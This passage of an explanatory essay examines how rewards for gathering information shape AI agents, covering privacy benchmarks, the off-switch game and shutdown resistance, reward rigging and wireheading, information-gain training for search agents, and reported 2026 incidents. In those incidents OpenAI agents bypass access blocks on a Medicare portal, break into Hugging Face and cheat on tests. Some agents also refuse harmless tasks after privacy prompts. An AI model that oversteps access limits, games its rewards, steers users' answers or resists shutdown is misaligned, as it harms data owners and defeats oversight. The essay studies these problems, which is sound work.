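People's reactions seem to fit the theory. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, showed 18 regular ChatGPT users 215 inferences that a language model had drawn from their conversations and that went beyond what they had said. For example, a request for help with a sick-leave email can suggest someone's role at work, how they get on with their manager and something about their health. The users reacted with more curiosity than distress, although most found at least one inference uncomfortable. They were much less comfortable with advertisers and outside apps using the inferences than with the chatbot company using them. The group was small, and people willing to hand over their chat histories are probably more relaxed about privacy than most.

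The law tends to rely on a simpler principle, data minimisation. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) defines it as collecting, using and sharing only necessary personal information, and calls it a core principle of many privacy laws. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) pairs it with purpose limitation, under which what counts as necessary depends on a stated purpose.

The legal principle and Nissenbaum's theory can lead to different conclusions. If the daughter asks the robot whether her mother has started drinking again, checking the bins may be necessary for the task, but it is hardly appropriate. Conversely, a nurse who is entitled to see the resident's medical record doesn't need it to bring her tea.

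Data minimisation can also conflict with Good's theorem, depending on what counts as necessary. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses a strict test, under which an item is necessary only if the agent could not complete the task correctly without it, so information that merely helps to confirm an answer doesn't qualify. Suppose the visitor log would raise the care robot's chance of finding the resident from 90% to 92%. Good's theorem implies that the robot should read the log, which is free and worth 0.2 points, but the strict test rules this out because the robot can do the errand without it. A designer who applies the strict test has to accept that the robot will find the resident slightly less often.

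### Choosing what the agent should find out

What an agent collects depends largely on which uncertainty the designer rewards it for reducing. Suppose an assistant recommends exercise classes. A user's profile has 20 independent traits, each equally likely to be yes or no. Five, such as whether she has a bad knee, determine which of 32 classes suits her best. The other 15, such as her religion and how she votes, make no difference. The assistant loses 0.2 points for each trait it looks up and receives a gain reward of 1 point per bit.

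| What the reward measures | Traits looked up | Information reward | After deductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty about the whole profile | 20 | 20 | 16 |
| Certainty about the best class | 5 | 5 | 4 |

If the assistant is rewarded for learning the whole profile, it gains a net 0.8 points from each irrelevant trait, so it collects 15 useless bits. It loses 0.2 points per irrelevant trait when the reward is for certainty about the recommendation, so it never asks about religion. The assistant has the same abilities and available data in both cases.

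The assistant needs even less information to answer a narrower question. Suppose it only has to decide whether a strenuous class is safe, which requires all five relevant traits to be favourable. It can stop at the first unfavourable trait, so it looks up 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 ≈ 1.9 traits on average.

Real traits are rarely independent, which weakens this protection. Suppose one of the 15, whether the user buys painkillers, matches the answer about her knee 90% of the time. Her shopping then provides 0.53 bits of information about the recommendation if the assistant doesn't yet know about her knee, but none if she has already told it. If she declines to discuss her knee, the assistant therefore has an incentive to go through her receipts. The *PrivacyPeek* tests include a similar case, in which an agent retrieves a list of purchases that it doesn't need and that could allow it to infer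 that the customer is pregnant.

Designers can also give the agent less detailed data. *Puda* (Maeda, Asai and colleagues, 2026) gave a travel-planning agent different amounts of information about 20 fictional people. Another language model scored the plans out of 5 for how well they suited each person.

| Information given to the agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 2.28 |
| Name, age, gender and address | 3.30 |
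| The same, plus interests chosen from a list of 810 categories | 4.20 |
| The same basic details, plus detailed browsing history | 4.32 |

Maeda and colleagues report that an agent given the categories achieved 97.2% of the score it achieved with the full browsing history. This slightly overstates how much the categories help, since an agent with no information would already get 53% by the same measure. The categories provided 88% of the improvement that the full history gave over the basic details, which is still a large share for a list that cannot include the name of a clinic or a lover. However, a language model had to read the whole browsing history to choose the categories. Maeda and colleagues intend this to happen under the user's control, but they used a cloud model in the experiment.

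More data about a user can even make a model's answers worse. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *LUNAR*, tested 19 language models on 300 requests from 150 simulated users. Each user had 12 weeks of records from apps for clothing, food, housing and travel. Every model personalised its answers better with only the relevant records than with all of them. The best score was 4.07 out of 5 with the relevant records and 3.90 with all the records. However, selecting the relevant records required someone to know in advance which ones mattered.

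They also had GPT-5.1 score the answers for privacy, taking points off for details likely to make the user uncomfortable, such as exact times and places or guesses about her personality. Models that personalised more tended to protect privacy less. Of the ten that scored above 3 for personalisation with the full records, six also scored above 3 for privacy. But Kimi-K2.6, one of those six, scored 3.83 for personalisation, and Gemini Flash, one of the other four, scored 3.90, so a model can protect privacy much better with only slightly less personalisation. The privacy score covers only what the answer shows the user, although every model had already read all of her records.

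### Rewarding an agent for not knowing

A narrow target removes the reward for learning private facts, but an agent may still learn them by accident without losing reward. *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning*, by Thomas, Hutin and Buffet, suggests a stronger approach for medicine and home automation. The designer writes a ρ-POMDP reward that rises with the agent's certainty about some facts and falls with its certainty about confidential ones.

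In the flat, the robot might need to know which room the resident is in but not whether she has a visitor. A suitable reward is

ρ(b) = −H(room) + w H(visitor),

where w is the weight on her privacy. Suppose the robot starts with 50/50 beliefs about both. A camera would settle both questions. A motion sensor would identify the right room 90% of the time and reveal nothing about visitors.

| What the robot uses | Entropy of room | Entropy of visitor | Reward if w = 1 | Reward if w = 0.3 |
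|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.70 |
| Camera | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| Motion sensor | 0.47 | 1 | **0.53** | −0.17 |

The robot chooses the motion sensor when the weight is 1 and the camera when the weight is below about 0.47, so the designer still has to decide how much her privacy should count.

This reward is not convex. Suppose the robot already knows the room. It gets 0 if it is certain that she has a visitor, 0 if it is certain that she hasn't, and w if it has no idea. If the reward were convex, the robot could get no more for having no idea than the average of the two certain cases, which is 0. A free observation can therefore lower the robot's expected reward, which gives it a reason to look away. The designer wants this, but planners that store expected reward as the highest of a set of straight lines can't represent this reward, because those lines can't form a peak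 in the middle. Rewarding correct guesses instead would not give the robot a reason to look away, because an agent with that reward never expects to lose by knowing more.

Thomas, Hutin and Buffet's planner can still handle such rewards. In one test, an agent in a looped corridor could declare itself "found", which earned it a reward for knowing where it was, or "lost", which earned it three times its uncertainty. The best policy is to declare itself lost and wander until it has no idea where it is. The planner scored about 62, while a planner that looked only one step ahead scored 31. But with a different setting for how widely it explored, the new planner also scored 31. No test required an agent to learn one fact while protecting another, so the use for privacy remains a proposal.

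The agent in the corridor became uncertain by moving about. The care robot could do something similar by inviting neighbours round at random, so that it could no longer predict when the resident had company. This is the reverse of the locked bedroom door example. Deducting points only for what each observation reveals about the resident's visitors would remove this incentive. Neither version of the penalty protects stored data. A robot that recorded video and never analysed it would be as uncertain as before, but anyone who obtained the file could see who had visited.

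### What language-model agents read and repeat

Agents built on language models usually have only their training and instructions to keep them from prying. *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such agents use private information only when a task requires it. Its 246 tasks ran on working copies of a shopping site, a discussion forum and a site for software projects. Each task came with a document, such as a chat between friends, that mixed useful details with irrelevant private ones. An agent failed the privacy test if it typed any of the irrelevant private details into the site.

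The agents then tried again with a prompt that explained data minimisation and gave examples.

| Model | Tasks with a leak, before | Tasks with a leak, after | Tasks completed, before | Tasks completed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 45.9% | 17.9% | 34.1% | 32.1% |
| GPT-4o | 36.2% | 8.5% | 45.5% | 41.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 25.2% | 10.6% | 48.0% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 11.8% | 7.7% | 33.3% | 29.7% |
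| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.8% | 6.1% | 40.2% | 38.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.8% | 6.5% | 35.0% | 30.9% |

The prompt helped every model, but it also caused a few tasks to fail, mostly because agents refused to do harmless things such as commenting on a post. Zharmagambetov and colleagues also asked five of the models directly whether sharing each detail would be acceptable, and concluded that such questions overestimate how well agents behave. Their comparison seems to mistakenly use the task completion rates instead of the privacy scores. With the right scores, the conclusion holds for the three GPT models but not for the two Llama models, which behaved better than their answers suggested.

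Those tests gave the agents the private details. Zhang, Han and colleagues examined what agents fetch for themselves, using 1,182 cases in which a narrower request was always enough. For example, an agent that needs two blood test results can ask for those two fields or for the patient's whole record, which includes her national identity number and home address. All ten models fetched data they didn't need, in 6.8% to 52% of cases. Models that completed more tasks generally fetched more unnecessary data, but not always. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.1 completed similar shares of their tasks (86.5% and 85.7%), but Claude Sonnet 4 fetched unnecessary data in 52% of cases and GPT-5.1 in 20.6%. An instruction to respect privacy cut the rate for GPT-5.1 to 11.8%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 still fetched unnecessary data in 36.5% of cases, down from 48.2%.

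Once an agent has read something, it may repeat it. Wang and Zhang ran five newer models on 389 tasks, using real email, chat and calendar software filled with invented records. The agents read 79.2% of the protected items and disclosed at least one in 46.8% of tasks. Wang and Zhang then had a second model check each outgoing message. Checking whether each fact was necessary for the task reduced leaks to 19.7% of tasks, and applying contextual integrity reduced them to 17.8%. Giving the agents such rules as instructions, with no check, reduced leaks only to about 41%. The checks hardly affected how helpful the agents were. But the agents still read about three-quarters of the protected items, so the checks do little for someone who objects to the agent knowing at all.

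Goel and Gurevych found that 12 of 15 agents leaked private details in more than half of their scenarios. They had searched for scenarios that would make agents fail, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, but they are still useful for comparing models. Claude Opus 4.7 included everything it should have in 81% of scenarios and leaked private details in 14%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro included everything it should have in 97% and leaked in 98%.

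Much of this overreach may be carelessness, since fetching a whole record is simpler than choosing fields. But *GapLeak* (2026) concludes that missing information drives agents to sources they have no permission to use, and that permission rules don't remove the risk while agents can still reach those sources.

### A reason to let her decide

An agent can serve people better if it knows what they want, but being unsure gives it a reason to let them overrule it. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, makes this argument with a simple model. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide. Only the human knows how good the action would be. As *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) explains, the robot's only objective is to benefit the human, so it has no separate reason to stay on.

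Suppose the care robot is about to throw out some old papers. Throwing them out is worth 10 points to the resident if she wants them gone and −10 if she doesn't, and the robot is 70% sure that she does. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 points. Switching itself off is worth 0. If it waits, she lets it continue when she wants the papers gone and switches it off when she doesn't, which is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 points, so the robot should wait. The 3 points it gains over acting at once are the value of perfect information about her wishes, which the robot gets by letting her decide whether to switch it off.

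Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state two key assumptions: the robot is uncertain about what the human wants, and the human is somewhat rational. The table shows the effect of making the robot more certain, and the effect of having the resident make the wrong choice 10% of the time.

| Robot's belief that she wants the papers gone | Act at once | Wait, if she never errs | Wait, if she errs 10% of the time |
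|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | **5** | **4** |
| 70% | 4 | **7** | **6** |
| 90% | 8 | **9** | 8 |
| 95% | 9 | **9.5** | 8.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

If the person never errs, waiting for her is never worse than acting, but the advantage of waiting shrinks to zero as the robot learns. If she sometimes errs, the robot does better to ignore her once it is more than 90% sure.

### When the reason runs out

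Eliezer Yudkowsky called this the problem of fully updated deference. The robot defers because it can learn from the resident's decision. Once it has learned everything it can from her, it has no further reason to wait, even if it is uncertain. If the robot were still only 70% sure, but she had forgotten what was in the papers and decided by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth 2 points and acting 4.

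The robot also has an incentive to reach that point, and the quickest way may be intrusive. Suppose her diary records whether she wants the papers. Reading it and acting on the answer is worth 7 points, while waiting for her to decide is worth 6 if she errs 10% of the time. So the robot prefers reading the diary to waiting, unless it loses more than a point by reading it. Keeping the diary out of the robot's reach protects her privacy and preserves the robot's reason to let her decide.

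If the robot's beliefs are accurate, she gets more of what she wants when it acts on them than when it waits for her decision, because she sometimes makes mistakes. A defender of the off-switch argument can therefore reply that nothing has gone wrong here. But people want an off switch mainly for cases in which the robot's beliefs are inaccurate. Suppose the robot is 95% sure in situations like this one but is right only 60% of the time. It expects to gain half a point by acting instead of waiting, when in fact acting is worth 2 points on average and waiting is worth 5. She may also mind being overruled about her own papers, whatever she wants done with them, and a robot whose model leaves that out can't learn it from any amount of evidence.

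A robot that no longer benefits from her decision may ignore it or even stop her from acting on it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) presents a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about agents that can affect how likely someone is to press their off button. Under Thornley's conditions, an agent that prefers the outcome in which the button stays unpressed will reliably prevent anyone from pressing it, and an agent with the opposite preference will press it. A robot certain that she wants the papers gone expects 10 points if it stays on and 0 if she switches it off by mistake, so it would hide the button if it could do so without losing points. According to *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), designers usually want an agent that people can safely turn off, that neither blocks nor forces its own shutdown, and that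 works effectively the rest of the time.

The argument for deference can also fail when the robot has seen something that the human hasn't. Suppose a pipe is dripping on some papers that the resident wants to keep, and only the robot can see it. If the robot waits for her decision, she will stop it from moving the papers, because she dislikes anyone touching them, and they will be ruined. A robot that wants exactly what she wants would therefore move them without waiting. *The Oversight Game* (2025) reports that Garber and colleagues (2025) proved more generally that private information can lead even an agent with the human's own goals to resist shutdown. Telling her about the pipe would solve the problem if there was time and she believed the robot. But each sensor that shows the robot more than she can see creates more situations like this, even if it reveals nothing personal about her.

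Designers can also give the agent a separate reason to accept being switched off. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) argues that adding a small set of utility functions is enough to keep an agent open to correction in an adapted version of Garber and colleagues' game. In the paper, the off switch counts as working only if an agent that waits and is then told to stop actually ends up off.

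### Steering the answer

An agent that learns its goal from people may also influence what they tell it. Suppose the care robot must find out whether the resident would rather watch television or go for a walk, and assigns each a probability of 0.5. If she wants television, the robot earns 10 points for setting it up. If she wants a walk, it earns only 4 points for taking her, because it is clumsy on walks. It earns nothing for the wrong activity. If it asks a neutral question and she answers honestly, its expected score is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 points.

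Suppose the robot says, "You'd rather stay in, wouldn't you?", and she agrees 90% of the time whatever she wants. If its designer has told it to take her answers at face value, it expects 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 points, but the result is worth 4.7 by her real wishes. The robot would give up to 2.4 points to ask the leading question. The tutor that pressed hands-on activities on students who preferred stories may have learned something similar.

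In *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (2020), Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent can push it, on average, towards an easier goal. They show that such an agent may refuse to learn, or may choose an action that is worse by every goal it considers possible. They also define a stricter condition, under which the agent learns its goal only from facts that its actions cannot change. Learning from a note that the resident wrote before the robot arrived would meet this condition, since the robot could decide when to read the note but could not change its contents.

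Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, had proposed a constraint for a closely related problem, an agent that tampers with its own reward signal. Their agent treats the signal as evidence about what people really want, and has two sets of probabilities. One set, B, predicts what signal r it will receive in a state s. The other, C, is its belief about which goal u is the true one, and it interprets every signal as if it were honest. The agent may take only actions for which both sets predict the same signals. Everitt and Hutter prove that every such action satisfies

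C(u) = Σᵣ B(r | s) C(u | s, r).

The agent's average belief about its goal after the signal must equal its belief before it. The neutral question meets this constraint because 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, the robot's earlier belief about the television. The leading question gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, so the constraint rules it out. The agent can still learn from the signal it receives. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking in a fridge, where you should learn that there is milk from seeing it, not from deciding to look. Holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes while you look would break the rule.

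They show that an agent without the constraint values actions exactly as an ordinary reward-seeking agent does, so it would tamper with the signal whenever doing so increased its reward. With the constraint, an action's value depends only on the state it leads to, judged by the agent's current beliefs about its goal. Their proof covers a single action followed by a single reward, and they leave open how to construct suitable starting beliefs. People's wishes are also fixed in the model, so it can't represent a robot that spends months persuading the resident to prefer television and then accurately records that she does.

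Reading her diary would also pass the test, because before opening it the robot expects to be, on average, as sure about the television afterwards as it is now. The constraint stops the robot from biasing what it learns about her, but doesn't limit how much it learns or where it looks.

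## Search agents trained and deployed to find answers

A search agent is a language model that answers questions by looking things up. It writes a query, reads the results, and then searches again or gives its answer. Developers usually train these agents by reinforcement learning on questions with known answers, and most have rewarded only the final answer. Since 2025, several research groups have also rewarded agents for the information each search finds.

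### Paying for every turn

A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), gives the agent the same question many times. It then makes the agent more likely to repeat what it did in attempts that scored above the group's average, and less likely to repeat what it did in the others. If every attempt gets the same score, the agent learns nothing from them, even if one attempt needed only one more search to find the answer. This happens most with small models and hard questions.

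Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, deal with this by scoring each turn, meaning one round of reasoning, searching and reading the results. After every turn they insert the correct answer, as if the agent were about to give it, and calculate how much probability the model assigns to it. The agent then carries on without seeing what they inserted. If the correct answer has L tokens a₁, a₂ and so on, and hₜ is everything in the attempt up to the end of turn t, the score is

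S(hₜ) = (1/L) Σⱼ log p(aⱼ | hₜ, a₁ … aⱼ₋₁),

and the reward for turn t is S(hₜ) − S(hₜ₋₁).

This is a difference reward, so a search that moves the model away from the correct answer loses points. It is also grounded, because it depends on the probability of the correct answer. The tutor that held the best conversations with its students had a reward of the same form.

In one example, the agent had to find when the mother of Augusta Marie of Holstein-Gottorp was born (22 November 1610). The rewards below are real, but the last column assumes, for illustration, that the model started with an average probability of 0.30 for each token of the answer.

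| Turn | What the search found | Reward | Probability per token afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Augusta Marie's own dates | −0.39 | 0.20 |
| 2 | Her mother's name | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| 3 | Her mother's dates | 0.78 | 0.69 |

The first search seems a sensible place to start, though Wang and colleagues treat it as a failure. It probably lost points because it returned a different birthday, which the model could confuse with the right one. Training doesn't necessarily discourage such a search, because each turn also gets full credit for the rewards of all later turns. Before rescaling, the first turn's credit is −0.39 + 0.45 + 0.78 = 0.84, plus the reward for the final answer.

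The researchers trained two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model with Google search as the tool and tested them on seven question sets. The scores are averages of F1, which measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how closely the words of an answer match the reference answer.

| What earned the reward | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| The final answer (GRPO) | 32.3 | 51.9 |
| Information gain | 34.6 | 53.5 |
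| Both | 48.9 | 60.2 |

The best earlier search agent in the comparison scored 53.9. The agents trained with both rewards also left better evidence for their answers. Wang and colleagues took questions that both the GRPO agent and their own had answered correctly, deleted the final answers, and asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to work out the answers from the remaining text. For agents using the larger model, Gemini recovered the answer from 92% of their agent's attempts and 89% of the GRPO agent's.

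Because the agents did well even when information gain was their only reward, Wang and colleagues conclude that agents can't game that reward. The result shows that training stayed stable without a reward for the final answer, unlike the runs that rewarded a model's own confidence. But it doesn't rule out gaming in general, and another group found that agents could game a very similar reward.

A grounded reward also depends on the quality of its answer key. One training question asked who wrote *Childhood*. The agent found Nathalie Sarraute's book of that title and lost 0.81 points, because the answer key listed Leo Tolstoy, who wrote a different book with the same title. The new agents did worse than GRPO agents on 3.6% of test questions, and Wang and colleagues mainly blame ambiguous training questions like this one.

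### Comparing a search with random documents

A turn's reward in this method mixes the effects of the agent's reasoning, its query and the documents it found. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *IG-Search*, try to isolate the query. They calculate the same score for the correct answer twice, once with the documents that the search found and once with random documents borrowed from other questions:

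reward for a search = score with the documents found − average score with random documents.

All results from earlier searches are kept, so finding the same fact again should earn little reward. The reward applies only to the words of the query. Three of the paper's examples show what the reward measures.

| Question | Score with documents found | Score with random documents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
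| Who is the father of the father of modern experimental psychology? | −1.82 | −3.54 | 1.72 |
| What is the capital of France? | −0.15 | −0.28 | 0.13 |
| When was the Eiffel Tower completed? | −0.42 | −0.18 | −0.24 |

The model needed to search only for the first question. It could already name the capital of France, and the small positive difference may arise only because random documents distracted it. It could also answer the Eiffel Tower question without searching, but the documents it found mentioned 1887 as well as 1889, which lowered its confidence. Liang and colleagues therefore count any difference smaller than 0.5 as zero.

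With the smaller Qwen2.5 model, adding this reward raised the share of exactly correct answers from 40.3% to 43.0%. (Exact matching is stricter than F1, so these figures aren't comparable with those of Wang and colleagues.) The improvement depended on several details of the reward. When Liang and colleagues applied penalties for unhelpful searches at full strength, the agent learned to avoid searching, and its accuracy fell to 39.1%, lower than with no information reward. They now reduce those penalties by 90%. An earlier version gave the bonus to every word in a query, so the agent learned to write abnormally long queries to collect more of it. Liang and colleagues fixed this by dividing the bonus by the length of the query.

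Later methods also use information gain in training. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* grows a tree of unfinished searches and allocates more of its budget to the branches with higher information gain, so the agent practises more on those. *Information-Gain Calibrated On-Policy Distillation for Deep Search Agents* (2026) uses information gain in distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher, and covers questions that include an image. Both methods rely on questions with known answers, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement limits their own method in open-ended work.

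*InfoPO* (2026) instead rewards an agent for getting feedback that changes what it does next. It measures how much the probability of the agent's next action changes when the feedback is hidden. This is closer to the value of information than a fall in entropy is. For example, a single reading from the care robot's 60% accurate microphone would earn almost nothing. But the reward isn't grounded, since misleading feedback also changes what an agent does. A user's remark about her health could also earn the agent a reward by changing only the wording of its next message. *InfoPO* also rewards the outcome of the task, which should limit such effects.

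### Needless searches and rewards for failure

Liang and colleagues found that their search agent, trained with an information reward, searched less on easy questions than a comparison agent trained without one. Where one search was enough, their agent averaged 1.3 searches per question and the comparison agent averaged 2.0. On questions that needed several searches, the averages were 2.4 and 2.3, respectively. By contrast, the care robot with a gain reward looked at the resident at every step.

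The likely reason is that the answer to a trivia question is fixed, unlike the resident's location, so the information runs out. On the easy questions, the first search yielded 1.18 nats per token on average and the second only 0.24. The comparison agent was rewarded for its final answer and for notes that contained the correct answer. A needless second search didn't reduce either reward, so training did little to discourage it.

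Wang and colleagues' method may also discourage needless searching, though only indirectly. Before training on the rewards, they subtract the group's average across all turns. If the average turn gains 0.3, a search that adds nothing counts as −0.3, which acts as a small penalty. But if most searches have made matters worse and the average is −0.3, the same useless search counts as a gain of 0.3.

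Agents can also collect a lot of information reward and still fail. *CIGPO* (2026), which applies a similar reward to agents that read evidence over several turns, reports the total information gain in 3,972 attempts.

| Outcome | Attempts | Average information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,811 | 4.06 |
| Partly correct | 390 | 3.28 |
| Wrong | 1,251 | 2.10 |
| Answer in an invalid format | 520 | 2.97 |

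The attempts in the last two rows scored zero on the task but account for about a third of the total information gain. Some of that gain was probably deserved, because raising the probability of the correct answer from 1% to 8% is a gain of about 2.1 nats, even though the agent will still usually answer wrongly. The paper also warns that correct attempts may show a higher gain because their questions were easier. It suggests withholding the reward when an answer is badly formatted.

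A case from Wang and colleagues shows that an agent can find useful evidence and still misuse it. The agent was asked which of two film directors was younger. It looked up their birth years, and one of its searches earned 0.42 points, but it then concluded that the man born earlier was younger.

### What these rewards leave out

The rewards for search agents depend on the question, the agent's attempt and, in most versions, the correct answer, but not on whose data the agent reads, whether it has permission, or how the search burdens anyone else.

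Suppose a public report raises the per-token probability of a correct answer from 0.2 to 0.6, while a confidential file raises it to 0.9. An agent earns log 3 ≈ 1.10 points for opening the report and log 4.5 ≈ 1.50 for opening the file. If it can access both, it earns more by opening the confidential file, unless something outside the information reward stops it.

Rewarding each turn may also reinforce trespassing more directly than rewarding the final answer does. If an agent reads a confidential file and still answers incorrectly, a reward for the final answer gives that attempt no credit. An information reward can credit the turn in which the agent opened the file. These rewards are useful because they let an agent learn from failed attempts, but in this case the agent would learn to trespass.

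None of the experiments with these rewards tested whether such training makes trespassing more likely, because the agents had no restricted files to find. Wang and colleagues gave their agents only a web search engine and at most ten turns. Liang and colleagues let theirs search a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018, at most five times per question.

### The Medicare statistics portal

Once developers deploy an agent, there is usually no answer key from which to calculate an information reward, so the incentive to gather information is implicit in the task. An incident in June 2026 shows how far an agent may go to find an answer, although it happened during a company's internal testing rather than in customer use.

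An OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics website for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, where it exploited a weakness in the public interface and retrieved both public and non-public files. According to the AI Incident Database, it reportedly bypassed repeated access blocks.

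| Date in 2026, Australian time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal |
| 12 August | By now, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness |
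| 24 September | The government makes the incident public |
| 28 September | OpenAI publishes an apology |
| 23 November | The government releases its correspondence |

In its email, OpenAI said that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. The company said it had found no evidence that the model accessed patients' records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or kept a way to get back into the server. Australian officials also knew of no access to personal Medicare information.

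OpenAI and the Australian government at first gave different public accounts of whether the agent had changed anything, which Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) compared on 24 September. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that the agent had written files to an internal server, while OpenAI's account mentioned only aggregate statistics and internal file names. The email, which became public later, largely settles this, because in it OpenAI had told the agency about the test file two weeks earlier. It remains unclear whether the agent wrote anything else.

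It is also unclear how many systems were involved. Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* that three other government systems were potentially compromised. In its apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its models accessed "Australian government websites in ways they were not authorised to", without limiting this to one site.

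Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, notes that Albanese also criticised the company's response. OpenAI took about eight weeks to record the incident and another four to report it, and it sent the report to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. The prime minister's office heard nine days later. OpenAI also apologised for its handling of the case. The direct harm seems to have been small, but an agent researching public spending had no good reason to continue after its access was blocked.

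### Other agents that went too far

In a more serious incident in July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that AI researchers use to share their work. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a cyber intelligence agency, explains that OpenAI was testing the models' maximum hacking ability. ORX's *OpenAI agent autonomously conducts cyberattack at tech firm in testing* reports that the models reached Hugging Face's live systems and internal datasets, although OpenAI had meant to keep them in an isolated environment.

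The company later published a 37-page report on its agents' behaviour. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026), agents had also hacked parts of OpenAI's own systems to cheat on tests or to move around more freely. Some had cheated on tests unrelated to hacking.

Most cases seem to have been much milder. ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026) covers OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had used Securities and Exchange Commission websites and Census Bureau data. OpenAI found no access to non-public information on the commission's sites, and said most of the activity it had reviewed was routine research on public pages.

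Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, found that agents apparently from OpenAI had made a crude, unsuccessful attempt to hack a Department of Education website. It also found agents using other government sites in unintended ways, sometimes against explicit usage policies, but couldn't clearly attribute all of this activity to OpenAI.

### How well the theory explains the incidents

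The Medicare case fits the theory of implicit incentives well. The agent had to find information, non-public files could have improved its answer, and apparently nothing in its training or instructions outweighed that benefit. It moved to the Medicare portal after failing to get data elsewhere. In the *Instrumental Choices* experiments, agents were likewise much more likely to take a forbidden shortcut when the official route was blocked.

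However, the public accounts don't describe how OpenAI rewarded the agent. OpenAI may have rewarded it for correct answers, for gathering information, for pleasing human judges, or for some mixture of these. The company says the incident happened during "internal training and evaluation", so it's unclear whether the agent was still learning. If it was, and reading the files improved its score, training could have made it more likely to do the same again. The case is therefore some evidence that a task can lead an agent to seek information too aggressively, but it isn't evidence that rewards like those of Wang and colleagues cause such behaviour.

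The agent may simply have been persistent, and would have pushed just as hard towards any other goal. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for the Hugging Face attack. Paubox's *OpenAI says its AI agent drove Hugging Face breach* quotes the company describing its models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution" to the test. The agents that hacked OpenAI's systems to gain more freedom of movement also support this explanation, because they were not only trying to obtain information. But a persistent agent can also be seeking information. If it has a research question, it will look for information, and the question helps determine which systems it tries to enter.

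Unclear permissions are another possible cause. Novaknown points out that the portal existed to give anyone statistics through an anonymous interface, so an agent had good reason to use it. Unclear permissions could also explain some of the milder cases on American government websites, where an agent may not have known the terms of use. They explain the Medicare case poorly if the agent did bypass repeated blocks, and they can't explain the attack on Hugging Face.

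Weak training on limits seems the most useful addition to the theory. The Medicare agent lacked the usual safeguards, and OpenAI acknowledged after the Hugging Face attack that its model had not stayed aligned with its instructions. An incentive to find the answer explains why an agent would try to get past an access restriction, but many agents have that incentive and still stop. OpenAI could test the explanations by giving the same agent equally difficult tasks, some that involve finding information and some that don't, and varying how clearly the rules forbid bypassing restrictions. If the agent broke in equally often on both kinds of task, persistence would be the better explanation.

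## Telling harmless curiosity from harmful information seeking

The agent that got into the Medicare portal had failed to find its answer elsewhere and kept looking, as a good researcher would. Persistence therefore doesn't separate harmful information seeking from useful curiosity. The cases so far suggest five tests that might:

1. Relevance: could the information change a decision in the task?
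2. Net benefit: is the benefit greater than the cost to everyone affected?
3. Non-interference: does the agent leave alone the thing it wants to know about?
4. Permission: do the norms of the setting allow this access?
5. Stopping: does the agent stop when the value of further information runs out?

They run into difficulty in five cases. A doctor orders a genetic test for an incurable disease because the patient wants to know whether she will develop it. A scientist gives volunteers a new drug to find out what it does. A safety monitor, a program that checks another AI system's actions, examines every payment that system makes and blocks the suspicious ones. An assistant needs to learn when its user's colleague will be back from leave. It finds her mailbox open on a shared computer and reads one email, which gives the date and nothing else of interest. The care robot has the resident's permission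 to use its camera, and keeps filming her after delivering the medicine.

| Case | Relevance | Net benefit | Non-interference | Permission | Stopping | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Yes |
| Scientist | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes | Yes |
| Safety monitor | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes | Yes |
| Assistant | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | No |
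| Care robot | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails | No |

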